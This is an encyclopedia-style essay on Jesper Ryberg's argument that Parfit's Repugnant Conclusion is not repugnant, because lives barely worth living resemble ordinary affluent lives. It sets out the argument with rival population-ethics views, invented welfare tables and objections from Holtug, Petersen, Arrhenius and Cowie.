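# Jesper Ryberg's defence of accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

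## The Repugnant Conclusion and the main responses to it

The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg holds that implying the Repugnant Conclusion does not count against an ethical theory. He argues that people find the conclusion repugnant because they picture a life barely worth living as wretched, when it is quite close to the ordinary life of an affluent person in a developed country.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It concerns two possible populations. Population A consists of at least ten billion people with excellent lives. Population Z is vastly larger, but everyone in it has a life only just worth living. The conclusion is that for any A, however large and happy, some big enough Z would be better, provided that nothing else of moral importance differs between them. Parfit found this repugnant and did not believe it,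 but he was troubled that he could not find an acceptable theory that avoids it. The search for one has since occupied much of population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

### The total view

The most direct argument for the Repugnant Conclusion comes from the total view, or totalism, which holds that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of welfare. Adding up welfare requires a scale with a zero, here called the neutral level. A life above this level is worth living for the person who lives it, and a life below it is not. The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, describes zero as a state in which it is a matter of indifference whether one continues or ceases to exist.

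Suppose that each of the ten billion people in A has 100 units of welfare, for a total of one trillion, and each person in Z has 1 unit. A Z of one trillion people then ties with A, and a Z of one trillion and one is better. In general, if A has N people at level h and the lives in Z are at level e, Z is better once its population exceeds N × h/e. If the people in A were a thousand times happier, or the lives in Z were at only a hundredth of a unit, the population Z needs would grow in proportion but remain finite.

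*The Repugnant Conclusion*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Ryberg wrote with the Swedish philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö, uses two cases to explain how Parfit came to the total view. In the first, a pregnant woman can take a simple treatment that will spare her child a permanent handicap. In the second, a woman who is not yet pregnant can have a child without the handicap if she waits a few months. Most people think that the first woman should take the treatment and the second should wait. But the woman who waits will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so her waiting makes nobody better off. If the reason to wait is still as strong as the reason to take the treatment, it seems to lie in how much good the outcome contains, regardless of who enjoys it. The total view is a straightforward way to express this idea, and it leads to the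 Repugnant Conclusion.

The problem also arises for people who reject utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by the total happiness they produce. Tännsjö, himself a utilitarian, points out in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) that other total views imply the conclusion too, among them prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse off before adding. Most people believe that they have some reason to make the world better when they can do so without breaking a promise, violating a right or sacrificing too much, and the comparison of A with Z assumes that none of these complications arise. According to Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the problem therefore reaches every moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. People who care about welfare need not prefer Z, but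 they need some ranking of A and Z and cannot avoid giving one by appealing to rights.

### Mere addition

Rejecting the total view is not enough by itself to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit found another argument that leads to it without assuming that the sum of welfare is what matters.

In outcome A, ten billion people have a welfare level of 100. Outcome A+ contains the same ten billion at 100 and another ten billion at, say, 80. Parfit called the change from A to A+ "mere addition" because the new people have lives well worth living and their existence affects nobody else. It is hard to see how adding them could make the outcome worse. Outcome B contains the same twenty billion people as A+, all at 92. B is better than A+ because average welfare rises from 90 to 92, total welfare also rises, and the inequality disappears. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than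 A, then B is better than A.

That is already uncomfortable. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) describes B as having twice as many people, all worse off, with worse housing, overcrowded schools, more pollution and less unspoilt countryside. The argument can then be repeated from B. Each round doubles the population, with newcomers at 80% of the existing level, and then brings everyone to 92% of that level. After fifty-five rounds, there are about 3.6 × 10^26 people, each with just over 1 unit. This is a Z, though a far more populous one than the total view required. Anyone who wants to stop before Z has to identify a round that made things worse, but every round has the same structure as the first.

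The argument has a gap, because "not worse than" is weaker than "at least as good as". A and A+ might not be fully comparable, in which case B could be better than A+ without being better than A. Parfit thought that A+ might be neither worse than A, nor better, nor equally good.

A variant closes the gap by having the addition benefit the people who already exist. Tännsjö says that it is implicit in *Reasons and Persons* but that Parfit never used it in defence of the conclusion, as he himself did in 2002. Huemer, who gave it the name "benign addition", needs only three worlds:

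| World | People and welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is now positively better than A, since the original million each gain a unit and the newcomers have lives above zero. Huemer supports this with a principle that is hard to reject, that if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would prefer one of them out of rational self-interest, then that one is better. Z is better than A+ because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. The last premise is transitivity, which says that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Huemer adds that one can build a suitable A+ whenever Z's total exceeds A's by any margin, and he takes this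 as support for the total view as well as for the Repugnant Conclusion.

The move from A+ to Z is the step in Huemer's argument most open to doubt. A million people fall from 101 to 3, losing 98 units each, so that 99 million others can gain 2 each. Someone who doubts that tiny gains to many can make up for severe losses to a few will object to this, even though average welfare rises. Tännsjö's version is less open to this objection because it lowers welfare in many small steps, none of which requires a large sacrifice from anyone. At each step, the better off lose less than an equal number of worse-off people gain, and more people with worthwhile lives come into existence. But his version relies on transitivity over a long chain of comparisons, while Huemer's uses it only once.

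### Ryberg's work and the Stanford entry

Holtug, Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues (2020), in *Bioethics Research Group and Beyond*, recall that Ryberg began a doctoral project on population ethics in 1993, in a small research group at the University of Copenhagen. Its members were consequentialists and welfarists, who judged acts by their outcomes and outcomes by how well lives go, but they disagreed about how welfare should be distributed. Ryberg published two papers on the Repugnant Conclusion in 1996. "Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion" argues against the idea that goods of a higher kind can block the conclusion. *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996) contains the argument discussed here. In it, Ryberg complains that philosophers had spent remarkably little effort on what he took to be the crux, whether the conclusion is repugnant at all, and he expected many readers to find his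 answer highly controversial.

Ryberg and Tännsjö edited *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2004), the first volume devoted entirely to the problem. Ryberg returned to his own argument in one of its chapters, *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living* (2004). Most of his later work, at Roskilde University, is on the ethics of punishment. But his chapter *More Lives Better Than Good Lives* (2026), in a collection of philosophical ideas, is about how hard the Repugnant Conclusion is to avoid.

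The Stanford entry dates from February 2006, and its authors have revised it since, most recently as Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö (2017). Two of the three think the conclusion is acceptable, which is relevant when reading their objections to the alternatives. In 2009 the entry sorted the responses under eight headings, the last of which was acceptance.

### What the alternatives cost

Some philosophers leave the measure of welfare unchanged but change how they combine it. The average view ranks populations by average welfare, so A, at 100, ranks above any Z at 1, and the mere addition argument fails at its first step because A+ has a lower average than A. But the view has two implications that few have been willing to accept. It ranks millions of people in torment above a single person in very slightly worse torment, and it ranks one extremely happy person above any number of people who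 are almost as happy.

A compromise lets each extra life count for less as the population grows, so that the value of adding good lives approaches a ceiling, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … approaches 2. If A's value is already above what any Z could reach, A is better. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version multiplies average welfare by a number that rises ever more slowly with population. Near the ceiling that number hardly changes, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the average. If ten billion people have a welfare of 100, adding one tormented life barely changes their average, whereas adding ten billion people at 1 roughly halves it, so the formula ranks adding the tormented life as better. This is an instance of what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add lives of negative welfare than lives of positive welfare. A later paper, *Revisiting variable-value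 population principles*, extends the problem to a much larger class of such formulas, given a fairly mild condition on how they behave in the limit.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life before adding. If the critical level is 5, each life in A contributes 95 and each life in Z contributes −4, so enlarging Z only makes it worse. But these views again lead to the Sadistic Conclusion. One new life at −10 contributes −15 and ten new lives at 2 contribute −30, so it is then better to add the one miserable life than the ten worthwhile ones. The level is also hard to choose, because it has to be high enough that a huge population just above it no longer seems repugnant, and low enough that creating people whose lives are plainly good doesn't count as making things worse.

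Other responses change what goes into the sum. Parfit's preferred response, which he still defended in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), is that no quantity of lesser goods can match some amount of the best things in life. Ryberg disputes that this helps. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige counts frustrated preferences against a life but gives no credit for satisfied ones, so no life is worth more than zero and there is no happy population A to compare with Z. On this view, a year of complete satisfaction is worth as much as a century of it, and a world of wonderful lives, each with one disappointed wish, is worse than an empty one. Fred Feldman, an American philosopher, adjusts the value of pleasure for desert. He holds that everyone deserves 100 units of pleasure merely for being a person. A life with all 100 is worth 200, and a life with only 1 is worth −49, which makes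 Z a very bad outcome. Arrhenius replies that "other things being equal" should cover desert too, and that when A and Z are equally good in that respect, Feldman's theory again ranks Z above A.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Strict versions ignore the welfare of anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes being compared. If A and Z contain entirely different people, as two distant futures would, they are either equally good or unranked on such a view, and the Stanford entry reasonably calls this unsatisfying. A strict view also ranks Huemer's three worlds in a circle. The original million gain in going from A to A+, so A+ is better than A. A+ and Z contain the same people, and Z is the better of those two. But the original million have 100 units each in A and only 3 in Z, so A is better than Z.

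The American philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have been ready to deny that "better than" is transitive, which blocks both the mere addition and benign addition arguments. Huemer replies with the money pump argument, in which somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with, but less money. The Stanford entry raises the more practical objection that if every available outcome is worse than some other, and the right act is the one with the best outcome, then no act is right. Arrhenius has also reformulated the mere addition argument in terms of what one ought to choose, without using transitivity. In that version every option is forbidden, so the paradox seems to reappear in another form even if transitivity is denied.

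### Two reasons for acceptance

Some theorists conclude from formal proofs that no satisfactory population ethics exists. Those who accept the Repugnant Conclusion are more hopeful, and the Stanford entry distinguishes two kinds of reason they give.

One argument for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is that theoretical considerations outweigh the intuition against it. On this view, the conclusion may well remain counterintuitive, but either the premises of the mere addition argument are harder to give up than the belief that A is better than Z, or every theory that avoids the conclusion implies something worse. The entry cites Tännsjö and Nils Holtug, a colleague of Ryberg's from the Copenhagen group, for this argument.

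The other defence is that the intuition is mistaken and will fade when people understand what they are comparing. Perhaps nobody can imagine billions upon billions of people, so nobody gives weight to the size of Z, the one thing in its favour. Or perhaps people misjudge what life in Z is like. Ryberg gives the second explanation, as the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie did before him, and Tännsjö gives both. A defence like Ryberg's depends on how far above the neutral level an ordinary affluent life is, not on benign addition or the failure of every rival theory.

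## Ryberg's argument that lives barely worth living resemble our own

Ryberg addressed Parfit's appeal to higher goods before defending the Repugnant Conclusion, because nobody would have to accept the conclusion if that appeal blocked it.

### Mozart, muzak and potatoes

The arithmetic that favours Z assumes that welfare, like ordinary positive numbers, has the Archimedean property. However small x is, and however large y is, some whole number n makes nx greater than y. Parfit denied that this holds for every kind of good. In his example, as the Stanford entry recounts it, people lose Mozart's music in the step from A to B, Haydn's in the step from B to C, and Venice in the next step. In Z they have only "muzak and potatoes". If no amount of muzak and potatoes makes up for losing the best things in life, A contains more welfare than Z however many people live in Z.

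Parfit made the idea more precise in 2016. One kind of good thing is lexically better than another if some number of the first is better than any number of the second, even though each additional good of the second kind improves the outcome as much as the one before. On this view, every life in Z keeps its full value, but the lives in Z together are never as good as A, however many there are.

In "Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion" (1996), Ryberg objected that some versions of the conclusion survive even if there are higher goods. One is easy to construct from Roller-Coaster Z, a case that Parfit later described and set aside. In this population people live as long as those in A and have all the same good things, including Mozart, but so much else in their lives is bad that the lives are barely worth living. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten billion people in A has 10,000 hours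 of great music, and that each person in Roller-Coaster Z has the same, along with suffering that cancels out 9,999 of those hours. Each life in Z then has a surplus of one hour. Once Z has more than a hundred trillion people, its total surplus of the higher good is larger than A's.

Parfit could reply that his 2016 principle compares whole lives of high quality with lives that are much less good, so it matters whether the music is concentrated in a few lives or spread thinly over many. That claim may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because the contrast between Mozart and muzak doesn't support it when both populations have Mozart.

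The appeal to higher goods also has a problem with gradual change. The Stanford entry describes a series of days, each very slightly worse than the one before, perhaps by a single pinprick in the left thumb. The first days are wonderful and the last are all muzak and potatoes. Suppose that, at every step, enough of the slightly worse days would be as good as any number of the slightly better ones. Repeating this step down the series, a huge number of muzak days would be as good as the wonderful ones. Anyone who denies this has to say that, somewhere in the series, some number of days is better than any number of days that are worse by a pinprick. Arrhenius proved a result of this kind in 2005.

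The proof relies on transitivity, so one way to resist it is to reject transitivity, as Stuart Rachels does. Rachels also defended higher goods in "A Set of Solutions to Parfit's Problems" (2001), and someone who holds both views can say that extra days make up for the loss at each step but not for the loss across the whole series. Parfit kept transitivity but denied that the comparisons are precise. In his view, sometimes neither of two goods is better and they are not exactly equal either, so a lexical difference can emerge across a series without a sharp boundary.

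Ryberg returned to the subject in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (2002), where he doubted that anyone had justified what he called the discontinuity view. On this view, no number of units of a lower pleasure can be worth more than one unit of a higher pleasure. The Swedish philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied to this article, rather than the 1996 one, in *Ryberg's doubts about higher and lower pleasures* (2003).

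How much trouble a graded series causes for discontinuity depends on how strong the superiority is supposed to be. "One unit of this is better than any amount of that" is a much stronger claim than "some amount of this is better than any amount of that", and the first can hold between the ends of a series without holding between any two neighbours. Here is an example with made-up values:

| Good | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units | Upper limit |
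|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 10 | 20 | 30 | none |
| Ballads | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 12 |
| Jingles | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

One opera is better than any number of jingles, but three ballads are better than one opera, and three jingles are better than one ballad. For adjacent goods in this ranking, it takes two units of the better good to outweigh any number of units of the worse one. The break between adjacent goods is therefore milder than the difference between opera and jingles would suggest. But the example only works because it caps the value of ballads and jingles, and Parfit refused to cap the value of worthwhile lives.

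None of this refutes higher goods, but it makes appealing to them a less attractive way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion than it first appears. Ryberg's main argument also requires rejecting them, because its comparison of affluent people's lives with those in Z assumes that ordinary goods and ordinary bads can cancel each other out. Affluent people can listen to Mozart and visit Venice. If an hour of Mozart outweighed any number of dull or irritating hours, their lives would almost automatically be far above the neutral level.

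### The premises

At the start of *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?*, Ryberg credits R. I. Sikora and Robin Attfield with having suggested earlier that the conclusion does not deserve its name. His own case has this structure:

1. The Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant because people think that lives barely worth living are far worse than normal privileged lives.
2. Lives barely worth living are not far worse than normal privileged lives.
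3. So the intuition against the conclusion rests on a mistake, and the conclusion loses most of its force as an objection to theories that imply it.

The first premise is a claim about psychology, and the second is about how good people's lives are. The third line follows only if we also assume that an intuition is poor evidence once we know it came from a false belief about the case. That assumption is hard to dispute. If someone judges a medical treatment barbaric because they think it is done without anaesthetic, they lose their reason for that judgement when they learn that the patient is asleep. They might find another reason to object to the treatment, as a critic of Ryberg might to Z, but the original reaction no longer counts for much.

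Ryberg can therefore debunk this intuition without rejecting moral intuitions in general. He relies on them himself. According to the Stanford entry, he objects in the same 1996 article that a theory of welfare on which no life can be worth living, such as Fehige's, is quite counterintuitive.

### An ordinary day, added up

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. According to an AI-generated abstract of Ryberg's 2004 chapter, *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, he supports it by arguing that much of the day in a normal privileged life is neutral, and that the experiences in the rest of it leave no large surplus of good over bad.

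The day below is invented to illustrate the idea, and the numbers are not Ryberg's. An hour scores zero if, judged by the experience alone, it makes no difference to the person whether they have it.

| Part of the day | Hours | Welfare per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine work | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Washing, dressing, chores and errands | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stressful work | 2 | −2 | −4 |
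| Commuting | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Tiredness and worry in the evening | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Absorbing work | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| Dinner with the family | 2 | +2 | +4 |
| A good book | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| **Whole day** | **24** | | **+1** |

Sixteen of the invented day's twenty-four hours contribute nothing, and the other eight contain 10 units of good and 9 of bad. By this count the day is barely worth living, with a surplus of 1, while someone in A who spends sixteen waking hours at +5 has a daily total of 80. Yet nothing terrible happens on the invented day, and plenty of office workers would recognise it and call it fine.

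Occasional highs and lows need not change the average much. Suppose the same person has two weeks of holiday a year at +20 a day and two weeks of illness or grief at −20. The average over the year is then about 0.9 a day.

However, the total depends heavily on scoring the eight waking hours of routine work and chores as zero. If they are mildly pleasant, at +1 each, the total rises from 1 to 9. If they are mildly unpleasant, at −1 each, it falls to −7, and the life is not worth living. Nobody can measure an hour of answering emails that accurately. The example therefore shows how an ordinary life could be close to neutral without seeming wretched, which gives some support to the second premise, but it can't establish that ordinary lives are that close.

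Ryberg's comparison is most natural for a life that has a normal mixture of small pleasures and small troubles and is slightly good overall. Readers tend to picture Z differently, as Parfit's life of muzak and potatoes, with nothing bad in it and hardly anything good. In 2016 Parfit conceded that this description was too simple for people like us. He thought some people would write long poems in their heads and live fairly well, while others would find such a life worse than nothing. He proposed instead that the inhabitants of the drab version of Z are beings with much simpler minds than ours.

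### Why people might overrate their lives

Most affluent people would say that their lives are much better than barely worth living. The abstract of the 2004 chapter lists selective memory, evolved dispositions towards self-preservation, and adaptive preferences as reasons to discount what they say.

Selective memory is the easiest of these to illustrate with the invented day. Someone who remembers the dinner, the book and the good hour at work, but forgets the stressful work, the commute and the evening's worrying, will rate the day at 10 when it was worth 1. Over a year, a wedding or a week in Italy is easier to recall than two hundred train journeys. Selective memory could also make people underrate their lives, since they remember humiliations and illnesses very well, so this explanation depends on which error is more common.

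Evolution gives a more general reason for suspicion. Animals that struggled to stay alive left more descendants, whether or not they enjoyed their lives. So we should expect people to be strongly attached to their lives even if those lives contain only a small surplus of happiness, and the strength of that attachment is weak evidence of how large the surplus is.

Adaptive preferences are those that people adjust to what they can get. A person who once wanted to be a musician may come to want the office job they have, and then rate their life highly because it matches what they want, although the hours at the desk feel no better than before. If welfare consists of the quality of experiences, this is a good explanation of why people overrate their lives, but if welfare consists of getting what you want, the adjustment really improves the person's life and they aren't overrating it.

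Even if all of these explanations are correct, they only weaken the testimony against the second premise. People whose testimony is biased could still have lives well above neutral. Showing that ordinary lives are close to neutral requires examining what those lives contain.

### Death, suicide and consciousness

The abstract also lists Ryberg's replies to objections that people act and feel in ways that would be odd if their lives contained so little net happiness. His general reply is that biological drives and people's focus on their goals often explain this behaviour and these feelings better than an assessment of net happiness does.

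Early death is probably the hardest of these for Ryberg. People think that someone who dies at thirty instead of eighty suffers an enormous loss. On the figures above, fifty years of ordinary days contain about 18,250 units of welfare, which a person in A gets in under eight months. It sounds absurd to say that someone who dies at thirty loses so little. Ryberg can reply that early death horrifies people for other reasons. The drive to survive makes them dread death however pleasant the years ahead would be, and because they live with goals in view, they see death as cutting off a career or a child's upbringing halfway through. This explains much of the dread. It is less convincing as an explanation of why people judge, on reflection, that death took something very valuable from the person who died, unless one already accepts that happiness is the only thing of value that person could have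 had.

The rarity of suicide is weaker evidence against him. If most lives were close to neutral, a fairly small misfortune would push many of them below it, so one might expect more suicides. But a life can be bad for the person living it without that person wanting to die. People fear dying and have families, and many have religious objections to suicide. The American philosopher Clark Wolf makes a similar point in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?* (2004), a chapter in the same volume as Ryberg's. He says that if people knew any child they conceived would always be just well enough off not to kill herself, most would see this as a strong reason not to conceive her. If he is right, people's lives can fall well below neutral before they kill themselves, and low suicide rates are compatible with a great many lives being close to neutral.

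The remaining objection is that people prefer being conscious to being unconscious. If the routine hours of the day really are neutral, people should be indifferent to spending them under a harmless anaesthetic and waking up with the work done. Many would refuse. On Ryberg's account, they may refuse because they are used to having and pursuing aims, and being unconscious feels like an interruption even when the hours they would miss contain no net happiness. This seems plausible for some hours but not for others, since plenty of people would take the anaesthetic for a commute or a long flight.

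A critic might say instead that being alive and conscious is good in itself, so that no waking hour is neutral. *The Neutrality of Life* argues against the broader idea that life itself is good. According to the paper, every version of that idea implies either that good human lives are worse than very long lives with no pleasure, knowledge or other goods in them, or that some very short lives of pure suffering are worth living. If each year of life adds a fixed bonus, for example, an empty life that lasts long enough is better than a good human life. If most of the bonus comes at the very beginning, it can outweigh the suffering in a very short life. The argument helps Ryberg against the claim that mere existence lifts ordinary lives well above zero, but it doesn't show that routine hours contain nothing else that is good.

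### Mackie, Hare and Tännsjö

In *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Ryberg's Roskilde colleague Thomas Søbirk Petersen groups him with J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Tännsjö, because all four hold that implying the conclusion does not count against a theory. They give different explanations of what is wrong with the intuition against it.

Mackie's view is the closest to Ryberg's. The Stanford entry cites his 1985 essay "The Parfit Population Problem" for the suggestion that a life in Z may not differ much from a normal privileged one. Eleven years later, Ryberg made that suggestion the centre of a defence, and in the 2004 chapter he explained why people would resist it.

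The entry cites Hare, a British utilitarian, only for the more general claim that our intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion mislead us. This fits his moral theory, which holds that our upbringing shapes our intuitions for ordinary cases, so they are unreliable in fantastic ones. Someone could agree with Hare and still think that life in Z is dreadful. Ryberg's argument depends on his being right about ordinary lives, not on a general distrust of intuitions about strange cases.

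Tännsjö also defends the resemblance. In Petersen's reconstruction, his first argument assumes that there is no difference between our lives and those in Z, which is stronger than Ryberg's claim that the difference is small. The second argument Petersen finds in Tännsjö's work is that if our lives are like those in Z, we cannot imagine a life in A, so we cannot compare A with Z by intuition and have no basis for calling it repugnant to rank Z higher. Tännsjö would then let the sum of welfare decide, as he does in *Why we ought to accept the repugnant conclusion* (2002). Neither of the two premises above depends on this second argument, though Petersen also traces its first step to the introduction that Ryberg and Tännsjö wrote together for their 2004 volume.

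Wolf also narrows the gap between lives in Z and our own, but he does so by setting a high standard for a life worth living, rather than by lowering our estimate of the lives we already have, as Ryberg does. Wolf counts a life as just above neutral if you would have no reason, for the child's sake, not to conceive someone who would live at least that well. By that test, he thinks, the people in Z are well enough off that he can hardly see anything repugnant about their world.

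## Objections to Ryberg's argument and the replies

Most critics of this defence respond to Tännsjö, whose version Petersen considered the most fully worked out. Their objections usually apply to Ryberg's version too, although he makes a weaker claim about ordinary lives.

### How much worse could an ordinary life get?

Nils Holtug made the simplest objection in a 1998 review of Tännsjö's book on hedonistic utilitarianism. He thought that his own life could be significantly worse and still be worth living. If he was right, his life was more than barely worth living, because a life just above neutral could not be significantly worse and still be worth living.

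Petersen imagines an affluent man who loses an arm in an accident and gives up golf and tennis, which he loved. He takes up chess and darts, but they don't come close to making up for the loss. Few people would say that his life is no longer worth living. Yet on the figures for the invented day in the previous section, an ordinary week has a surplus of only 7 units. If golf and tennis gave him 10 units a week and chess and darts give him 2, his weekly total falls from 7 to −1. The example is a problem for Ryberg as well as Tännsjö, since both hold that an ordinary life has only a small surplus.

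Tännsjö replies that people adapt. Members of a disabled people's organisation told him that they had at first thought life had lost its meaning, but later found it different rather than worse. Petersen accepts that there is good evidence for this in many cases, but doubts that it is true in all. For a year he taught philosophy twice a week at a day centre for mentally ill people. Everyone he talked to there said that therapy and medication made their lives worth living, though significantly worse than before the illness.

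Both men rely on conversations and on what people say about their own lives. Ryberg could discount what the patients say, because he thinks that selective memory and the drive to survive lead people to overrate their lives. But then he can hardly use Tännsjö's reply, which takes disabled people at their word. He would also have to accept that many of the patients are wrong to think their lives worth living. Tännsjö is prepared to say something similar, and suggests that many ordinary lives may be below neutral. That view is consistent, but it is a strong claim to accept on such thin evidence.

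Petersen also suggests that affluent people may underrate their lives. Someone who goes to prison or develops a mental illness may see more clearly how good their life was before. This is possible, though people who miss their old lives may also remember them as better than they were.

Ryberg has a better reply. A loss can be large for the person who suffers it but small compared with the distance to A. Suppose that people in A have a welfare level of 100, an ordinary affluent person is at 6, and illness brings that person down to 2. The patient has lost two-thirds of their welfare and still has a life worth living, as Holtug and Petersen say, but both 6 and 2 are far closer to Z than to A. This keeps a version of Ryberg's second premise, but only by making people in A enormously better off than we are, which makes the conclusion harder to accept for another reason.

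### The distance between A and Z

Arrhenius and Holtug argue that Tännsjö makes the wrong comparison. His premises compare Z with our own lives, not with A, so they could be true even if ranking Z above A is repugnant. The same objection applies to Ryberg's two premises.

In a test that Petersen quotes, Arrhenius assumes that everyone alive today has very low positive welfare, say eight billion people at 2 units each. In one future, the population stays the same and everyone rises to 100, for a total of 800 billion units. In the other, everyone stays at 2 and new people join them at the same level. Once the population passes 400 billion, the total view ranks this second future higher. Arrhenius thinks the first future is obviously better. Nobody who agrees with him can be making the mistake that Ryberg describes, because the test assumes that they already live at 2 units.

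Petersen accepts the general objection but doesn't find Arrhenius's answer obvious. He imagines a choice between giving your seventy-year-old father a drug that would make him very happy until he is 120, and having a child whose life would be as good as yours and your father's are now. He doubts that the drug is clearly better. He may be right, but the case doesn't support the total view. If the figures above are welfare per year, the drug adds at least 4,900 units (98 a year for fifty years), while a child who lives for eighty years at 2 gets 160, so the total view strongly favours the drug. Anyone who would rather have the child must have some other reason, such as wanting to be a parent or disliking happiness that comes from a drug.

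A stronger reply is that Arrhenius's test gives readers a reason to prefer the first future that has no counterpart in the original comparison. The same eight billion people are alive in both futures, and each of them is 98 units better off in the first. Many people think it is more important to help existing people than to create new ones. Parfit's A and Z need not have any inhabitants in common. If the eight billion at 100 were all new people, many readers would presumably still prefer that future, but they couldn't do so for the sake of anyone alive today.

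The philosopher Christopher Cowie also supports Ryberg. He argues that if a large sacrifice of quality for quantity were repugnant in itself, it should be just as repugnant higher up the scale. He compares 99 million people at 10,000 units of welfare each with A's ten billion people at 100. A has slightly more total welfare, but each person has a hundred times less, the same drop as from A to a Z at 1. Yet Cowie finds ranking A higher far less repugnant, if at all. He concludes that people's reaction to Z depends a good deal on what they think life there is like, as Ryberg's first premise says.

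This is useful support, because Petersen had complained that Tännsjö cites nobody who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion for the reason he gives. But it is hard to imagine a life at 100, let alone one at 10,000. Perhaps Cowie is unmoved by the higher comparison only because he can't picture what those 99 million people would have.

Tännsjö thinks this kind of difficulty already makes our intuitions about A worthless. Arrhenius replies that the very good lives only need to be logically possible, and Petersen agrees, because moral philosophers often test principles on cases that could never happen. They are right that A can serve as a test case, but it is less clear how much weight to give our reaction to lives that nobody can picture.

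In his 2020 paper, Tännsjö tries to describe versions of A that we can picture. In one, the people in A have days just like those of people in Z but live for many hundreds of years. For example, ten billion people who each live for 8,000 years have as much welfare as a hundred successive generations of ten billion who each live for 80. It is far from obvious that the long-lived population is better. In another, A consists of ten billion blue whales that are never hungry or worried, each with 1,000 units of welfare over a lifetime. The people in Z spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed and a third quite happy, which leaves them at +1.

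Tännsjö doubts that the whale world seems better, and he argues that we should trust the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion only if it survives in every version of the case. This rule is demanding because, as he acknowledges, a single A population with no better Z population would make the conclusion false. A critic can therefore agree with him about the whales and still reject the conclusion because of the case of ten billion extremely happy humans. Tännsjö replies that the objection then depends on something special about those human lives, such as their higher pleasures, which we should examine separately.

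### A life or a day that is barely worth living

Petersen points out that "a life barely worth living" can mean two things. On what he calls the global interpretation, the welfare in the whole life adds up to just above zero. On the local interpretation, each day is just above neutral, so a long life can contain a great deal of welfare.

Eighty years of the invented office day from the previous section, at +1 a day, come to 29,200 units, but a life that is barely worth living on the global interpretation might come to only 1. It could even be what Petersen calls a "beep-life", which is neutral from beginning to end except for one good moment. Such a life is clearly different from the ordinary life of an affluent person.

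Ryberg needs the local interpretation to argue from what an ordinary day contains that our lives resemble those in Z. But Parfit's conclusion is about whole lives, and the total view implies it on both interpretations. Suppose that people in A have eighty years of days at +80. According to the total view, just over 800 billion people with eighty years of days at +1 would be better, and so would about 23 quadrillion people whose whole lives each came to 1 unit. Someone might accept the first outcome because the people in it are like us, but that is no reason to accept the second.

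Ryberg can reply that a life's total welfare may be close to zero without its being a beep-life. Half its days might be worth +5 and half −5, with one unit left over. Such a life has the ups and downs of an ordinary one, and its days are on average only one unit worse than the office worker's. The office worker would lose that much by reading his book for forty minutes instead of an hour. Petersen agrees that Tännsjö's view works better for lives of this kind.

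Ryberg's argument still doesn't work for every version of Z. In Parfit's Short-Lived Z, people live only as long as some flowers bloom. Parfit found this version significantly less repugnant because a happy day or an ecstatic hour can still include some of the best things in life. His reason doesn't depend on these lives resembling normal privileged lives, and neither a life that short nor a beep-life resembles one. Ryberg's argument can make some versions of Z easier to accept, but the total view implies the other versions as well.

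### Does anyone know what life in Z is like?

Cowie argued in 2017 that nobody has a clear enough idea of a minimally good life to draw any interesting conclusion from the Repugnant Conclusion. To show that ordinary lives are close to neutral, as Ryberg suggests, we would need to measure how good or bad experiences are and weigh their duration against their intensity. We would also need records of them over whole lives and a method for adding them up. Cowie knew of nothing close to this. He noted that Ryberg called his own judgement "highly impressionistic", and wondered why Ryberg was so confident in it.

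Wolf's test doesn't settle the matter either. Under this test, we consider whether we would have a reason, for a child's sake, not to conceive it. Cowie imagines a child who will live on less than three dollars a day, with little schooling, few political freedoms and a low life expectancy. Wolf might think this life falls below the neutral level. Someone else might reply that billions of people have had lives like it, with the usual highs and lows, and that it is fine to create another. Cowie finds both answers reasonable. The test therefore allows a neutral level high enough for life in Z to be quite good, or low enough for it to be grim.

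The same uncertainty counts against Holtug, who is no more entitled to say that his life could be much worse and still be worth living. Cowie therefore rejects the confident claims on both sides. But the result is much better for Ryberg than for his critics, because if we can't tell whether Z is worse than A, we can't use the Repugnant Conclusion to refute the total view. That is what Ryberg set out to show, and he doesn't need his second premise to do it.

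The British philosopher John Broome had reached a similar position for a different reason. He thinks the neutral level is vague, so we can call a life good only if it is above every acceptable place to draw the line. The lives in Z then have to be fairly good, and Parfit agreed that a conclusion about "reasonably good" lives would be significantly less repugnant. More evidence could in principle end the ignorance that Cowie describes, but it wouldn't remove this vagueness.

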